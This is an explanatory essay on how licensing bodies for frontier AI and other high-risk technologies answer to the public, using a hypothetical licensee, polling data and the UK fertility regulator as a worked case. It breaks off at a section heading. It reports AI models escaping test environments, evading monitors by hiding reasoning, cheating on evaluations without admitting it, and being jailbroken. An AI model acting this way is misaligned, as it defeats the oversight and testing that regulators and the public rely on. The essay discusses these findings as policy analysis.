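# Public accountability of licensing bodies for high-risk technologies, including frontier AI

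## What a licensing body decides and to whom it answers

A licensing body is a public authority that decides who may carry on an activity that the law otherwise forbids. Governments use such bodies for technologies whose failures can hurt many people or be hard to reverse, such as nuclear reactors, new medicines, airliners and, in the UK, fertility treatment. The body grants, refuses, varies or withdraws permission, usually on technical evidence that few outsiders can check, so the public has to rely on its judgement. Public accountability means that the body must explain that judgement to someone who can question it and act on the answer. Legislators and researchers have recently proposed licensing the most capable AI models, which no UK authority currently has the power to approve or refuse.

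### Licences and their alternatives

In the strict sense, a licence is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The authority grants it case by case and can attach conditions to it, suspend it or withdraw it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the broader term "authorization" for any written permission from a governmental body to conduct specified activities. In its safety glossary, licensing, certification and registration are forms of authorization, and "licence" normally refers only to the main permission to operate a whole facility.

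Notification requires much less of an operator. The company tells the regulator what it intends to do, and the regulator makes no decision about it. Registration puts the operator on an official list, typically once it has met criteria that are the same for everyone. Operating without registering may be an offence, so registration can closely resemble licensing. The practical difference is how much judgement the authority exercises in each case.

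Certification by a private body is a commercial service in which an auditor confirms that a product meets some standard. A product that fails may lose customers but stays legal unless a statute prohibits it. The term can be confusing because some public licences are also called certificates. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a production certificate for building copies of it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers both as models for approving frontier AI.

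Under liability alone, a company needs no permission to start, but people it harms can sue afterwards. That gives the company a reason to be careful, though a weak one where the damage could exceed everything it owns or where victims cannot trace the cause. Regulators often combine liability with licensing. The IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), a draft guide for national regulators, lists liability insurance among the matters that licence conditions should cover.

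*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes regulating AI in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, would later have to submit a risk assessment before each run, and might eventually have to wait for the regulator's approval. Only the last stage is a licence, because a regulator that receives a risk assessment but cannot refuse the run leaves the decision to the company.

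ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that, according to a parliamentary committee, developers deal with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, on a voluntary basis. The committee also found that regulators can neither test a system before release nor prevent its release. By contrast, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) compared UK regulators of medicines, food, finance, transport, energy and communications, and all of them have a statutory basis. None of these sectors treats voluntary standards as sufficient.

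### Frontier AI and open-weight models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, a category that included GPT-4 in 2023 but no longer does. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) emphasises that such a model can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs one task. This makes it hard for an assessor to list in advance what the model will do. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter. Users have good reasons to want this. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions data that must stay on the user's premises, reproducible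 research and work that needs an audit trail. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank CFG, points out that nobody can recall published weights, and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by training the model further. The same report puts open-weight models only a few months behind closed ones.

### One application from submission to withdrawal

Suppose Parliament has created a hypothetical licensing body for frontier AI, and a fictional company called Ferrant wants to train a new model and sell access to it. The stages below follow the IAEA's draft guide, adapted from reactors to AI.

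Ferrant's engineers talk to the body's staff months before they apply. The IAEA encourages such contact, especially for first-of-a-kind designs, and a frontier model is nearly always the first of its kind. The IAEA also wants the regulator to acknowledge publicly that the talks are happening and to share their outcome. This matters because early private meetings give an applicant an opportunity to shape the tests it will later face.

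The submission identifies Ferrant and its owners (including any foreign control) and describes what Ferrant wants to do, for how long, and the main risks. Its core is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the activity is acceptably safe. For a training run, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would call for evidence on the model's likely capabilities and risks, information security details, and testing plans. Under the nuclear guide, Ferrant would also have to arrange an independent check of its safety assessment before submitting it.

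The body assesses the company as well as the model. Its staff check whether Ferrant has the people, money and management to keep its promises, and they need unrestricted access to premises and safety documents to do so. This work is expensive. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's figures for 2022, the UK's nuclear regulator had about 670 staff and a budget of roughly £90 million a year, and the medicines regulator had about 1,180 staff and £120 million.

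The assessors also need criteria to assess against, and the IAEA expects a regulator to set clear acceptance criteria for the safety analysis. The UK has no such criteria for frontier AI, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps. The Committee says the Government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. If ministers don't decide, Ferrant's assessors will end up doing so themselves in what looks like a technical review.

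A licensing body can grant limited permission instead of fully approving or refusing an application. Evidence on a new technology is usually incomplete, and medicines regulators have had the same problem with gene editing and cell therapies. *Biomodifying the 'natural'* (Mourby, Bell and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "adaptive regulation" for accepting more flexible evidence where the usual kind is hard to obtain. Ferrant's licensing body does this cautiously, granting a two-year licence for access through Ferrant's own servers and refusing permission to publish the weights.

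A license comes with legally binding conditions. The IAEA's guide groups them into technical limits, operating procedures, administrative matters, inspection and enforcement, and the response to abnormal events. Ferrant's conditions might limit the computer systems that the model can control without human approval and require the company to store the weights securely, carry insurance, and report any serious incident within three days.

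Ferrant's model is harder to monitor than a reactor because Ferrant will change it every few weeks. The nuclear procedure for modifications still applies fairly well. The licensee classifies its changes by importance for safety and sends the significant ones to the regulator for approval. The regulator also checks the classification. New research, a change of owner or an accident at a similar installation can prompt a new assessment.

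After eight months, the model breaks out of a test environment. The body suspends the licence and Ferrant shuts down access, but the company remains responsible for safety during the suspension. If Ferrant's new evidence doesn't satisfy the body, the body permanently withdraws the licence. These measures work only because the weights have stayed on Ferrant's servers. If the body had allowed Ferrant to publish them, withdrawing the licence would bind Ferrant but wouldn't stop others from using their copies. The body's control over an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on its initial licensing decision.

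### Accountability as Bovens defines it

In this story, Ferrant answers to the licensing body, which must itself answer to someone. The usual starting point for describing this accountability is a definition by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

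The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes several things often mistaken for accountability. Transparency does not qualify, because a body can publish everything without any particular forum examining it. Consultation is excluded because it feeds views into a decision beforehand, whereas an account comes afterwards. Control is broader than accountability, since a minister can control a regulator by giving it orders without asking it to justify anything.

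Scholars have disputed whether the last element belongs in the definition of accountability, and some would require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens insists that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely providing information, but he prefers the softer word "consequences" because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still secure redress. This seems right for licensing, since a regulator has little reason to explain itself carefully to people who can do nothabout the answer.

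Bovens's later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that either exists or does not. A statute can create the mechanism, which may or may not also make the body trustworthy, that is, competent, honest and reliable at its task.

Ferrant's regulator would be accountable to several forums. It would answer to a minister, to Parliament through that minister, to the courts, to auditors and perhaps an ombudsman, and to its specialists' professional peers. It would also answer, more loosely, to interest groups and the public. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which each forum applies its own criteria. A court would ask whether the regulator had followed the law in licensing Ferrant, and a select committee might ask why the decision took fourteen months.

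The opposite problem is that of "many hands", where outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a decision. The UK committee's plan could have this problem. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would set the limits of acceptable risk, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the requirements. There are sound reasons for dividing the work this way, but if an approved model did serious harm, each of the three could blame the other two unless the record showed which of them had decided what.

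Designers of licensing bodies have four main devices for meeting Bovens's conditions, and each supplies a different part.

A licensing body's membership determines who the actor is. A named panel that makes the decision itself is easier to question than a department that has processed a file. Lay members, who have no professional or financial tie to the field, can also challenge the specialists before the vote. In Bovens's terms, however, this is participation rather than accountability, and a panel cannot serve as the forum for its own decisions.

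A licensing body explains and justifies a decision by giving reasons. If it publishes the facts it found, the matters it weighed and why they led to the decision, a forum has something definite to test. Without those published reasons, a critic of the Ferrant licence could object to the outcome but would have to guess at the argument for it.

Regular reporting shows how a licensing body behaves over time. Fifty decisions together may reveal that the body has never refused a large company, even if the reasons for any one decision read well. But reports need a reader with some power to act on them. Bovens doubts that public panels and published inspection results amount to full accountability, because the possibility of judgement and sanction is often missing.

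Challenge is the only one of the four that can supply all three of the questions, the judgement and the consequences, because an appeal body or a court can demand answers and may be able to overturn the decision. But it applies only to decisions that somebody has the standing, money and motive to contest.

### Five questions for any scheme

Licensing schemes differ a great deal in their legal detail. Five questions bring out the differences that bear on accountability.

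1. What needs approval? It may be a training run, a release, or the company itself. ControlAI, a campaign group, would license developers whose models pass thresholds of computing power and general intelligence. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) considers scaling requirements to the computing power used in training, and notes that newer models gain much of their performance from computation at the time of use, which may favour a test of capability. Whatever falls outside the line needs no licence, and nobody has to give an account of it.

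2. Who decides? The answer should name the people who vote, say who appoints them, and show whether they or a minister set the level of acceptable risk.

3. What reasons does the body give? A bare announcement that Ferrant has met the requirements leaves a forum almost nothing to examine.

4. What does the body publish? The IAEA would have regulators make licences public except for security-sensitive and commercially proprietary information. With frontier AI those two exceptions could cover most of the file.

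5. Who can challenge the decision? *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* counts it in favour of approval regulation that its procedures protect aggrieved developers. The IAEA's guide goes further and would let individuals and societal groups contest the grant of a licence. Under a scheme with only the first kind of protection, Ferrant could appeal against a refusal, and the people exposed to its model could not appeal against an approval.

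## Trust, trustworthiness and what an approval tells the public

People who cannot appeal against an approval still have to decide how much weight to give it. If the hypothetical licensing body approves Ferrant's model, a hospital manager thinking of buying access learns only that some officials looked at the evidence and were satisfied, so the weight the approval deserves depends on how trustworthy those officials are.

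### Trust in the technology, the company and the regulator

People can trust a technology, the company applying to use it and the body that licenses the company to different degrees. British polling cited in an essay from the think tank Chatham House puts optimism about AI at 18%, trust in technology companies to build it responsibly at 18%, and trust in the government to regulate it responsibly at 14%. Optimism is not quite the same as trust, and a single figure for AI hides a lot of variation. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of survey research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that support can differ widely from one task or application to another.

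Licensing lets people rely on their trust in the regulator when they don't trust the company. A patient who trusts the people who checked a drug's trials does not also have to trust its manufacturer. The 14% is therefore the most awkward of the Chatham House figures, because a licensing scheme would require people who distrust AI companies to rely on an authority they may trust even less. People might trust a statutory body at arm's length from ministers more than they say they trust "the government" in a poll, but nobody can assume that they would.

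### O'Neill's distinction

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, that trying to raise a low trust figure is the wrong aim. Other people give or withhold trust, so an institution cannot obtain it directly. Trust also benefits the people who give it only when they place it well. Bernard Madoff's investors trusted him with billions, and a campaign that made them trust him more would have made them worse off. An institution can, however, be trustworthy and give others evidence that it is. O'Neill summarises this order as "trustworthiness before trust" in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*

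Trustworthiness in this sense always concerns a particular task. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work for the UK's assessment of university research, quotes her as looking for competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters". For a licensing body, each needs its own evidence. Competence means that the staff can tell a safe application from an unsafe one. Honesty means that the published account of a decision matches what the panel thought. Reliability means that the same application would get the same decision next month, or if a larger company submitted it. The 2009 lecture adds motivation. Regulatory capture belongs under this heading, because assessors who hope to work for Ferrant may be competent and still favour it.

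O'Neill thinks polls are a poor guide to trust and trustworthiness. She cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI survey in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. These are attitudes to a type of professional, and people can hold them without evidence. A person can reasonably trust doctors in general while mistrusting the one who treated her badly. People can also trust too much or too little. Madoff's investors trusted him too much, and parents who refused the MMR vaccine for fear of its effects exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

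This seems right about what polls can prove, but a licensing body does need some actual trust to function. If hospitals ignore its approvals, its careful assessments do little to help them choose. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) makes a similar point about politics, that people who want oversight but distrust the institutions offered may resist a technically sound scheme. Surveys are reasonable evidence about that risk if one reads the questions closely.

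### What people say they want

*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a nationally representative poll of 1,928 UK adults, run in late 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Imogen Parker is an associate director. 89% of respondents said that independent regulation of AI was important, and 1% said that it was not at all important. 89% also agreed that AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe", even if this slowed things down. 85% wanted the government or regulators to be able to remove harmful tools from public access, and 82% wanted mandatory safety testing.

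CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports the first of these results somewhat differently, as 89% support for "an independent regulator for AI, equipped with enforcement powers". But a respondent can think independence is important in whatever regulation exists without wanting a new body, and the questions about powers were separate.

An earlier survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes suggests how much the wording of the question matters. According to NatCen, the research organisation, 58% of the public thought in 2024/25 that an independent regulator should oversee AI. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports that over 75% of a sample of more than 3,500 UK residents favoured oversight by government or independent regulators rather than by private companies alone. The gap between 58% and 89% is far too large to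 be sampling error. For comparison, Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* gives a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points for its survey of 2,911 UK adults. Opinion may have moved during the year, but the more likely explanation is that respondents find it easier to call something important than to choose who should do it.

A survey of 24,493 people, conducted in 2024 and 2025, asked more directly whether respondents supported creating an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports majorities in all 11 countries surveyed, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results*, from polling with YouGov, report that 71% of British respondents favoured a licensing regime and 74% favoured making AISI a regulator. ControlAI campaigns for both policies, so its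 choice of questions deserves some caution, though its figures are no higher than those from academic researchers.

American surveys distinguish support for oversight from trust in whoever would provide it. In March and April 2025, Sargent and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", and 78% gave a score of 6 or more out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "None of the above". The researchers treat this answer as having no opinion, but it could equally be a rejection of everyone on the list. The question was also about running AI systems, which is a different job from licensing them.

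The polling company Verasight (2026) asked 1,690 US adults similar questions in June 2026. It found that 81% supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of AI systems deemed risky, and 89% wanted companies to publish the results of all their internal safety tests. Yet only 30% said they trusted the US government more than developers such as Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe. Many people apparently want officials to have a power they do not especially trust them to use well. Parker reports similar distrust in Britain, where 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

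None of these questions described an actual body with members, a budget and rules of procedure, so respondents were endorsing the idea of a regulator. A badly designed one could lose that support quickly.

### The argument for openness, premise by premise

If trust should follow trustworthiness, a licensing body has to give people some means of judging it. The usual case for doing this through openness has four premises:

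1. Members of the public cannot assess a frontier model for themselves.
2. They therefore have to rely on the body that licenses it.
3. It is reasonable to rely on the body only if there is evidence that it is competent, honest and reliable.
4. Openness supplies that evidence.

The conclusion is that the body should publish its reasons, its record and its mistakes.

The first premise is true of the risks that matter most. Nobody learns from daily use whether a model would help an attacker disable a power station, although users do find out that a chatbot invents references, and outside researchers can examine an open-weight model in some depth. Companies are also telling outsiders less than they used to. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2026) reports that AI companies' average score on an academic transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that only four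 of 13 companies had comprehensively evaluated risks before release.

The second premise is too strong when applied to customers. O'Neill points out that shoppers who know little about computers can still judge a brand name and a guarantee, and a hospital could likewise ask for an insurer's opinion or decline to buy. But people who never chose the product have no such options. If a criminal uses Ferrant's model to attack a water company, the people it supplies bear the risk whether or not they have heard of Ferrant. They rely on the licensing body involuntarily, and they have the strongest claim to know how it works.

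The third premise is better in a weaker form, which requires only that evidence about the regulator exists and that somebody independent, with the skill and motive to examine it, has access to it. Airline passengers can sensibly fly without having examined the aviation regulator themselves, because they know that crashes are rare and can reasonably suppose that journalists, pilots and accident investigators would raise the alarm if the regulator were failing. A new AI licensing body would start without a safety record, so public trust in it would have to depend mostly on outside scrutiny.

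The fourth premise has the most problems. An untrustworthy body has good reason to hide its untrustworthiness, so it will choose to publish only what flatters it. Even complete publication may be useless to the people it is supposed to help. O'Neill's example is the medical consent form, which satisfies the rules but which many patients cannot understand. Simplified information is easier to understand but less accurate. A school league table that counts exam passes treats all subjects as equivalent, which few people believe. Reporting can also distort the work itself, because staff tend to focus on what they know outsiders will count. A body that published its average decision time, for example, would give its assessors a reason to hurry.

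O'Neill also notes that institutions had spent twenty or thirty years strengthening accountability while polls generally reported falling trust. She takes this as a sign that the remedy may be wrong. The inference is loose, since trust might have fallen further without the reforms, and she accepts that real malpractice explains part of the decline. Still, anyone who promises that publication will make a regulator popular needs to explain why these reforms coincided with reports of falling trust.

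The objection regulators are likely to feel most keenly is that openness exposes errors, people remember errors, and a good body may end up less trusted than a secretive bad one. Openness should reduce trust in a bad body. But when a good body loses trust, people may refuse something that would have helped them because they wrongly distrust a sound approval, as the MMR case shows. How often this happens is an empirical question, and researchers have run experiments on it with published reasons and with regulators' reports. The risk is smaller if the body publishes each error alongside the number of decisions it got right. Two unsafe approvals sound like a scandal to a reader who doesn't know that there were 78 approvals in all.

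A licensing body should publish whatever would let a competent outsider tell it apart from a worse one. This is the part of the argument that still holds, and it is narrower than the claim that openness builds trust. A numerical example shows what such a body would need to publish.

### One hundred applications

Suppose a licensing body receives 100 applications, 80 for safe models and 20 for unsafe ones, and nobody knows in advance which are which. The table compares a careful body, a lenient body and one that picks 78 applications at random.

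| | Careful | Lenient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models approved | 76 | 80 | about 62 |
| Unsafe models approved | 2 | 18 | about 16 |
| Total approved | 78 | 98 | 78 |
| Total refused | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| Unsafe share of approvals | 2.6% | 18.4% | 20% |

Before any decision, a given model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Approval by the careful body cuts that to 2.6%, so its licence is useful evidence of safety. Approval by the lenient body cuts it only to 18.4%, and approval by the random body leaves it at 20%. But all three bodies could issue identically worded certificates, and a hospital manager who saw only the certificate could not tell which kind of body had granted it.

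Suppose the bodies now publish how many applications they refuse. The lenient body stands out, with two refusals against the careful body's 22. But the public can interpret that difference only if it knows roughly how many bad applications arrive. If staff had persuaded the weakest applicants to withdraw during the private meetings before submission, two refusals in 100 might be exactly right, so the body should count withdrawals as well. Refusal counts don't distinguish the random body from the careful one, because both refuse 22 applications.

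Published reasons could expose the body that decides at random, which will have refused about 18 safe models and approved about 16 unsafe ones. A specialist who compares its decisions should notice that the grounds for refusing one company apply equally to another that got its licence. This check is weak because capable staff can write a persuasive justification for almost any decision afterwards.

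Outcomes are harder to misrepresent, but they take time to appear. Suppose that each unsafe model has a 10% chance per year of causing an incident that becomes public, independently of the others, and that all the approved models enter use together. The careful body, with two unsafe models in use, then has an 81% chance of a first year without incidents. The random body, with 16, has a chance of about 19%, so one year without incidents is weak evidence that a body is careful. After three years the chances of a clean record are about 53% and less than 1%, and the two bodies are easy to tell apart. A frontier AI regulator might handle far fewer than 100 applications, so the public would have to wait longer to judge it, and some incidents would be too serious to accept as a way of testing a regulator.

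Outcomes also can't reveal mistaken refusals. The careful body refused four safe models, and because nobody used them, no later event will show that they were safe. If outsiders judged a body only on incidents, it could improve its record by refusing nearly everyone. The main protections against this are appeals by the companies it refuses and the reasons it gives for its decisions.

### Whether anyone can yet tell a safe model from an unsafe one

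The careful body in the example gets 94 decisions out of 100 right. No regulator has shown that it could be similarly accurate about frontier AI, and recent work by the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives reason to doubt that one could. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) notes that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Incidents, including one during AISI's own testing, show that the systems sometimes do not. Developers therefore rely heavily on monitors, which are often other AI models that review a system's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces while working.

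AISI found that this check is getting weaker. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

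This evidence mostly concerns oversight of models in use, but it also matters for approval. A licensing body that was unsure about Ferrant's model could grant a limited licence and rely on monitoring to catch whatever its assessors had missed. The less reliable the monitoring is, the more the assessors need to catch before approval. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, so the body could not easily estimate how much protection a monitoring condition would provide.

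Tests before release have weaknesses too. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Tests can also be too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in May 2026 two models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's limited set of cyber tests. Scores that high give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

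Tests of safeguards have the opposite problem. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI had evaluated 22 models, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards, and that every one was vulnerable to jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's safety rules. If a licence required a model to resist all jailbreaks, the licensing body would have had to refuse all 22, and the test would not have helped it choose between them. Measures of degree are more useful. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, and a regulator could set a minimum time. It would still have to decide how many hours are enough. Raconteur also notes that institutes in different countries use different methods, which has led some critics to reject such tests as a basis for calling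 any model safe or unsafe.

A statute could largely fix the separate problem of access. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Anthropic had already released another model, Mythos 5.1, without giving AISI access beforehand. The following month, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation under agreements that remain voluntary, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A licensing body could refuse permission to any company that withheld its model. Once it had access, it would face the same scientific problems as AISI and would also have to reach a decision.

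Testing can therefore justify some refusals, because a demonstrated dangerous behaviour is good evidence that a model is unsafe in that respect, but it cannot at present justify a general statement that a model is safe. In an honest approval, the licensing body would state only that its assessors ran certain tests for a certain time, found nothing that met the criteria for refusal, and judged the remaining uncertainty acceptable under the conditions they imposed. For Ferrant's model, the published notice would have to list the hazards that nobody knew how to test for, since a hospital manager who read "approved" would otherwise assume that someone had checked for them.

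## The UK fertility regulator as a worked case

Some British advocates of AI regulation want to borrow from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which has licensed fertility clinics and research on human embryos since 1991. It was the world's first body of its kind, and it publishes its procedures in enough detail for an outsider to follow an application through them. But for one treatment, the public could read about approvals for years before learning the results.

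### The Warnock committee

Louise Brown, born in July 1978, was the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Lord Glenarthur, a junior health minister, later told Parliament that there had been wonder and hope but also "some disquiet about where this new technology might lead" (Hansard, 1984). In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies and safeguards. The result was the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock report.

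Six of the 16 members were doctors and one ran a research unit on mammalian development. The others included lawyers, social workers and a professor of theology. Their hardest question was how long scientists should be allowed to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory. Biology did not provide an answer, because development is continuous and no single stage matters more than the rest. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested a limit of 17 days, and the British Medical Association suggested 14. An argument based on the capacity to feel pain would have put the limit at about 22 days, minus a safety margin.

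The committee chose a limit of 14 days, just before the primitive streak usually appears. It took the streak to mark the start of the embryo's development as an individual. It wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety, and it wanted Parliament to make any breach a crime.

Seven of the Warnock committee's 16 members signed dissents on embryo research. Three opposed all research on human embryos, and another four opposed creating embryos specially for research. The committee's report firmly recommended that Parliament settle the second dispute by legislation rather than leave it to the licensing body. The body would then decide individual applications within the limits Parliament had set.

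The committee wanted the licensing body to be independent of government, health authorities and research institutions. It would need doctors and scientists, but the report called it "not exclusively, or even primarily, a medical or scientific body". The committee asked for substantial lay membership and a lay chair to give the public confidence that no sectional interest controlled the body. It also asked for an annual report to Parliament listing the licensed clinics, the research in progress and the number of embryos used.

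Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, following the Warnock report of 1984. Emma Cave, an academic at Durham University, thinks the report has held up well and offers a model for other ethically charged science.

### Who counts as a lay member

The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), in force since 1 June 2026, define a lay member as a member of the Authority who neither is nor ever has been:

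- a doctor registered under the Medical Act 1983;
- concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body;
- directly concerned with commissioning or funding research that involves such keeping or use, or an active participant in a decision to do so.

The rule on lay members is strict about professional background. Even a retired GP who never treated an infertile patient cannot be a lay member. The rule is much less strict about money, which it mentions only in connection with research funding. Someone who owned shares in a chain of clinics, or advised one on its marketing, could arguably qualify.

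Separate rules on conflicts of interest have to cover such people. *Schedule 1 The Authority*, the part of the 1990 Act that governs membership, requires anyone with a direct or indirect interest in a licence to disclose it and normally take no part in the decision. If they do take part, the decision has no effect. The HFEA also publishes a register of interests, and members declare interests at every meeting. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 25 September 2025* (2025) record that one member declared freelance advisory work in the fertility sector and another declared consultancy work there.

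The chair and deputy chair must both be lay. Of the remaining members, at least a third but fewer than half must have one of the listed professional backgrounds. An authority of 12 must therefore have exactly four professional members and eight lay members. Eight lay and five professional members attended the September 2025 meeting.

The guarantee applies to the membership as a whole, not to each vote. A third of the members is enough for a meeting, and if most of those present are professionals, the chair may stop a vote but does not have to.

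The health secretary appoints every member, for up to three years at a time, and can remove one who misses meetings for six months or is unfit for the role. These rules protect the HFEA fairly well against domination by doctors, but less well against a minister who wants compliant members and can decline to reappoint the others.

### Open meetings and closed decisions

The full Authority usually meets at least six times a year. Anyone may attend its ordinary meetings, and the HFEA posts recordings on its website. A meeting may begin with a private session for legal updates, commercially sensitive matters and anything else the chair reasonably wants to keep private.

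The minutes name the people present but do not usually show who made which comment or how each member voted, though members can insist on having their own vote recorded. Anonymity lets members change their minds and gives them some protection from campaigners in a contentious field. But it also makes it hard to discover whether a member always sides with the clinics. The recordings partly compensate, since listeners can hear who is speaking.

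These public meetings deal mostly with policy, performance and money. Smaller groups decide on particular licences and treatments, and the standing orders set a different composition and voting rule for each.

| Group | Who decides | Typical work | If the vote is tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Licensing Panel | Three HFEA employees | Licence renewals, routine inspection reports, changes of premises | Cannot happen with three votes |
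| Licence Committee | Up to seven members, with a quorum of three | New research licences, serious incidents, suspension and withdrawal | The application or proposal fails |
| Statutory Approvals Committee | Up to five members at a meeting, with a quorum of three | Embryo testing for new conditions, mitochondrial donation | The chair has a casting vote |

The staff panel has no lay members in the statutory sense, because its members are employees and do not sit on the Authority. When officials are unsure where a case belongs, they are to presume that it goes to the panel. Leaving the decision to staff is sensible when a clinic wants to move to a new building, and the panel's chair reports to every Authority meeting. But a patient who hears that the HFEA has a lay majority may not realise that three members of staff renewed her clinic's licence.

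The Licence Committee handles complex and controversial cases. If a university applies for a licence to study early embryos, for example, an HFEA inspector writes a recommendation, and the university normally gets a chance to comment before the committee sees it. Members receive the papers about a week ahead and must not discuss them with anyone outside the meeting. The committee decides in private, based on the papers. A legal adviser attends, as does a scientific adviser if the chair wants one, but neither can vote. Members cannot abstain. If the committee rejects an adviser's advice, it must record why and send the record to the applicant.

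The regulator's rule on tied votes favours leaving things as they are. A new applicant is refused on a tie, which puts the burden of doubt on the person who wants to do something new. But a proposal to suspend or withdraw an existing licence also fails on a tie. If a committee with this rule had split three to three after Ferrant's model broke out of its test environment, the model would have stayed on sale. For a technology that can do serious harm quickly, a tied vote on suspension should probably suspend the licence, at least for a few weeks while the committee gathers more evidence.

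The ordinary Licence Committee's protocol sets no quota for lay members, although the Authority's chair appoints the committee and can balance its membership. Lay members must form a majority only when an applicant contests a proposed decision.

The committee must record the reasons for every decision in its minutes. The reasons must set out the facts it found, what it considered (including any expert advice) and why it reached its conclusion. For a research licence, the committee must also explain why the project needs to use human embryos. If it adds special conditions, it should explain why they are proportionate. The staff panel must give reasons in the same form.

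The HFEA publishes committee minutes under its publication policy, so the public can read these reasons. But they are written for "the person concerned", meaning the applicant or licence holder, who should learn "in broad terms" why the committee decided as it did. A clinic can follow a short explanation because it already knows its own file, but an outsider needs more detail to tell whether the HFEA treated two clinics alike.

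### Contesting a refusal

An applicant has two chances to contest a refusal within the licensing system. If the committee intends to refuse, it first sends a notice, and the applicant has 28 days to ask for a chance to respond. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Procedure for Revocation, Variation or Refusal of Licences)* (2009) regulations, as originally made, three or five people consider the case on paper or at a hearing. Most of them must have no professional interest in the field. They normally come from outside the Authority, and the committee that issued the notice cannot hear the response.

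After a final refusal, the applicant can appeal to a separate Appeals Committee. *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Appeals) Regulations 2009* give it seven members and bar current and former HFEA members and staff, as well as licence holders, from serving. The chair and deputy must have been lawyers for at least ten years. Most members must have no professional interest, but at least one member with such an interest must sit on each appeal so that the panel understands the science. The committee can consider new evidence and must sit with an odd number of members. The appellant has to show that the original decision should be overturned, and the committee gives written reasons within seven days.

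The appeals process is a fairly serious safeguard, but the HFEA appoints the people who hear appeals against it, and it must remove any who have, in its own opinion, brought the Authority into disrepute. A regulator sensitive to criticism might take that view of members who overturned several of its decisions in a row, even though they would be doing their job. Members under investigation can state their case before the HFEA decides. A new statute could avoid the problem by giving someone else the power to appoint and remove members.

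The procedure also serves only people who want to get or keep a licence. A patient or campaigner who thinks the HFEA should have refused a licence has no equivalent appeal and would have to ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful.

### Mitochondrial donation

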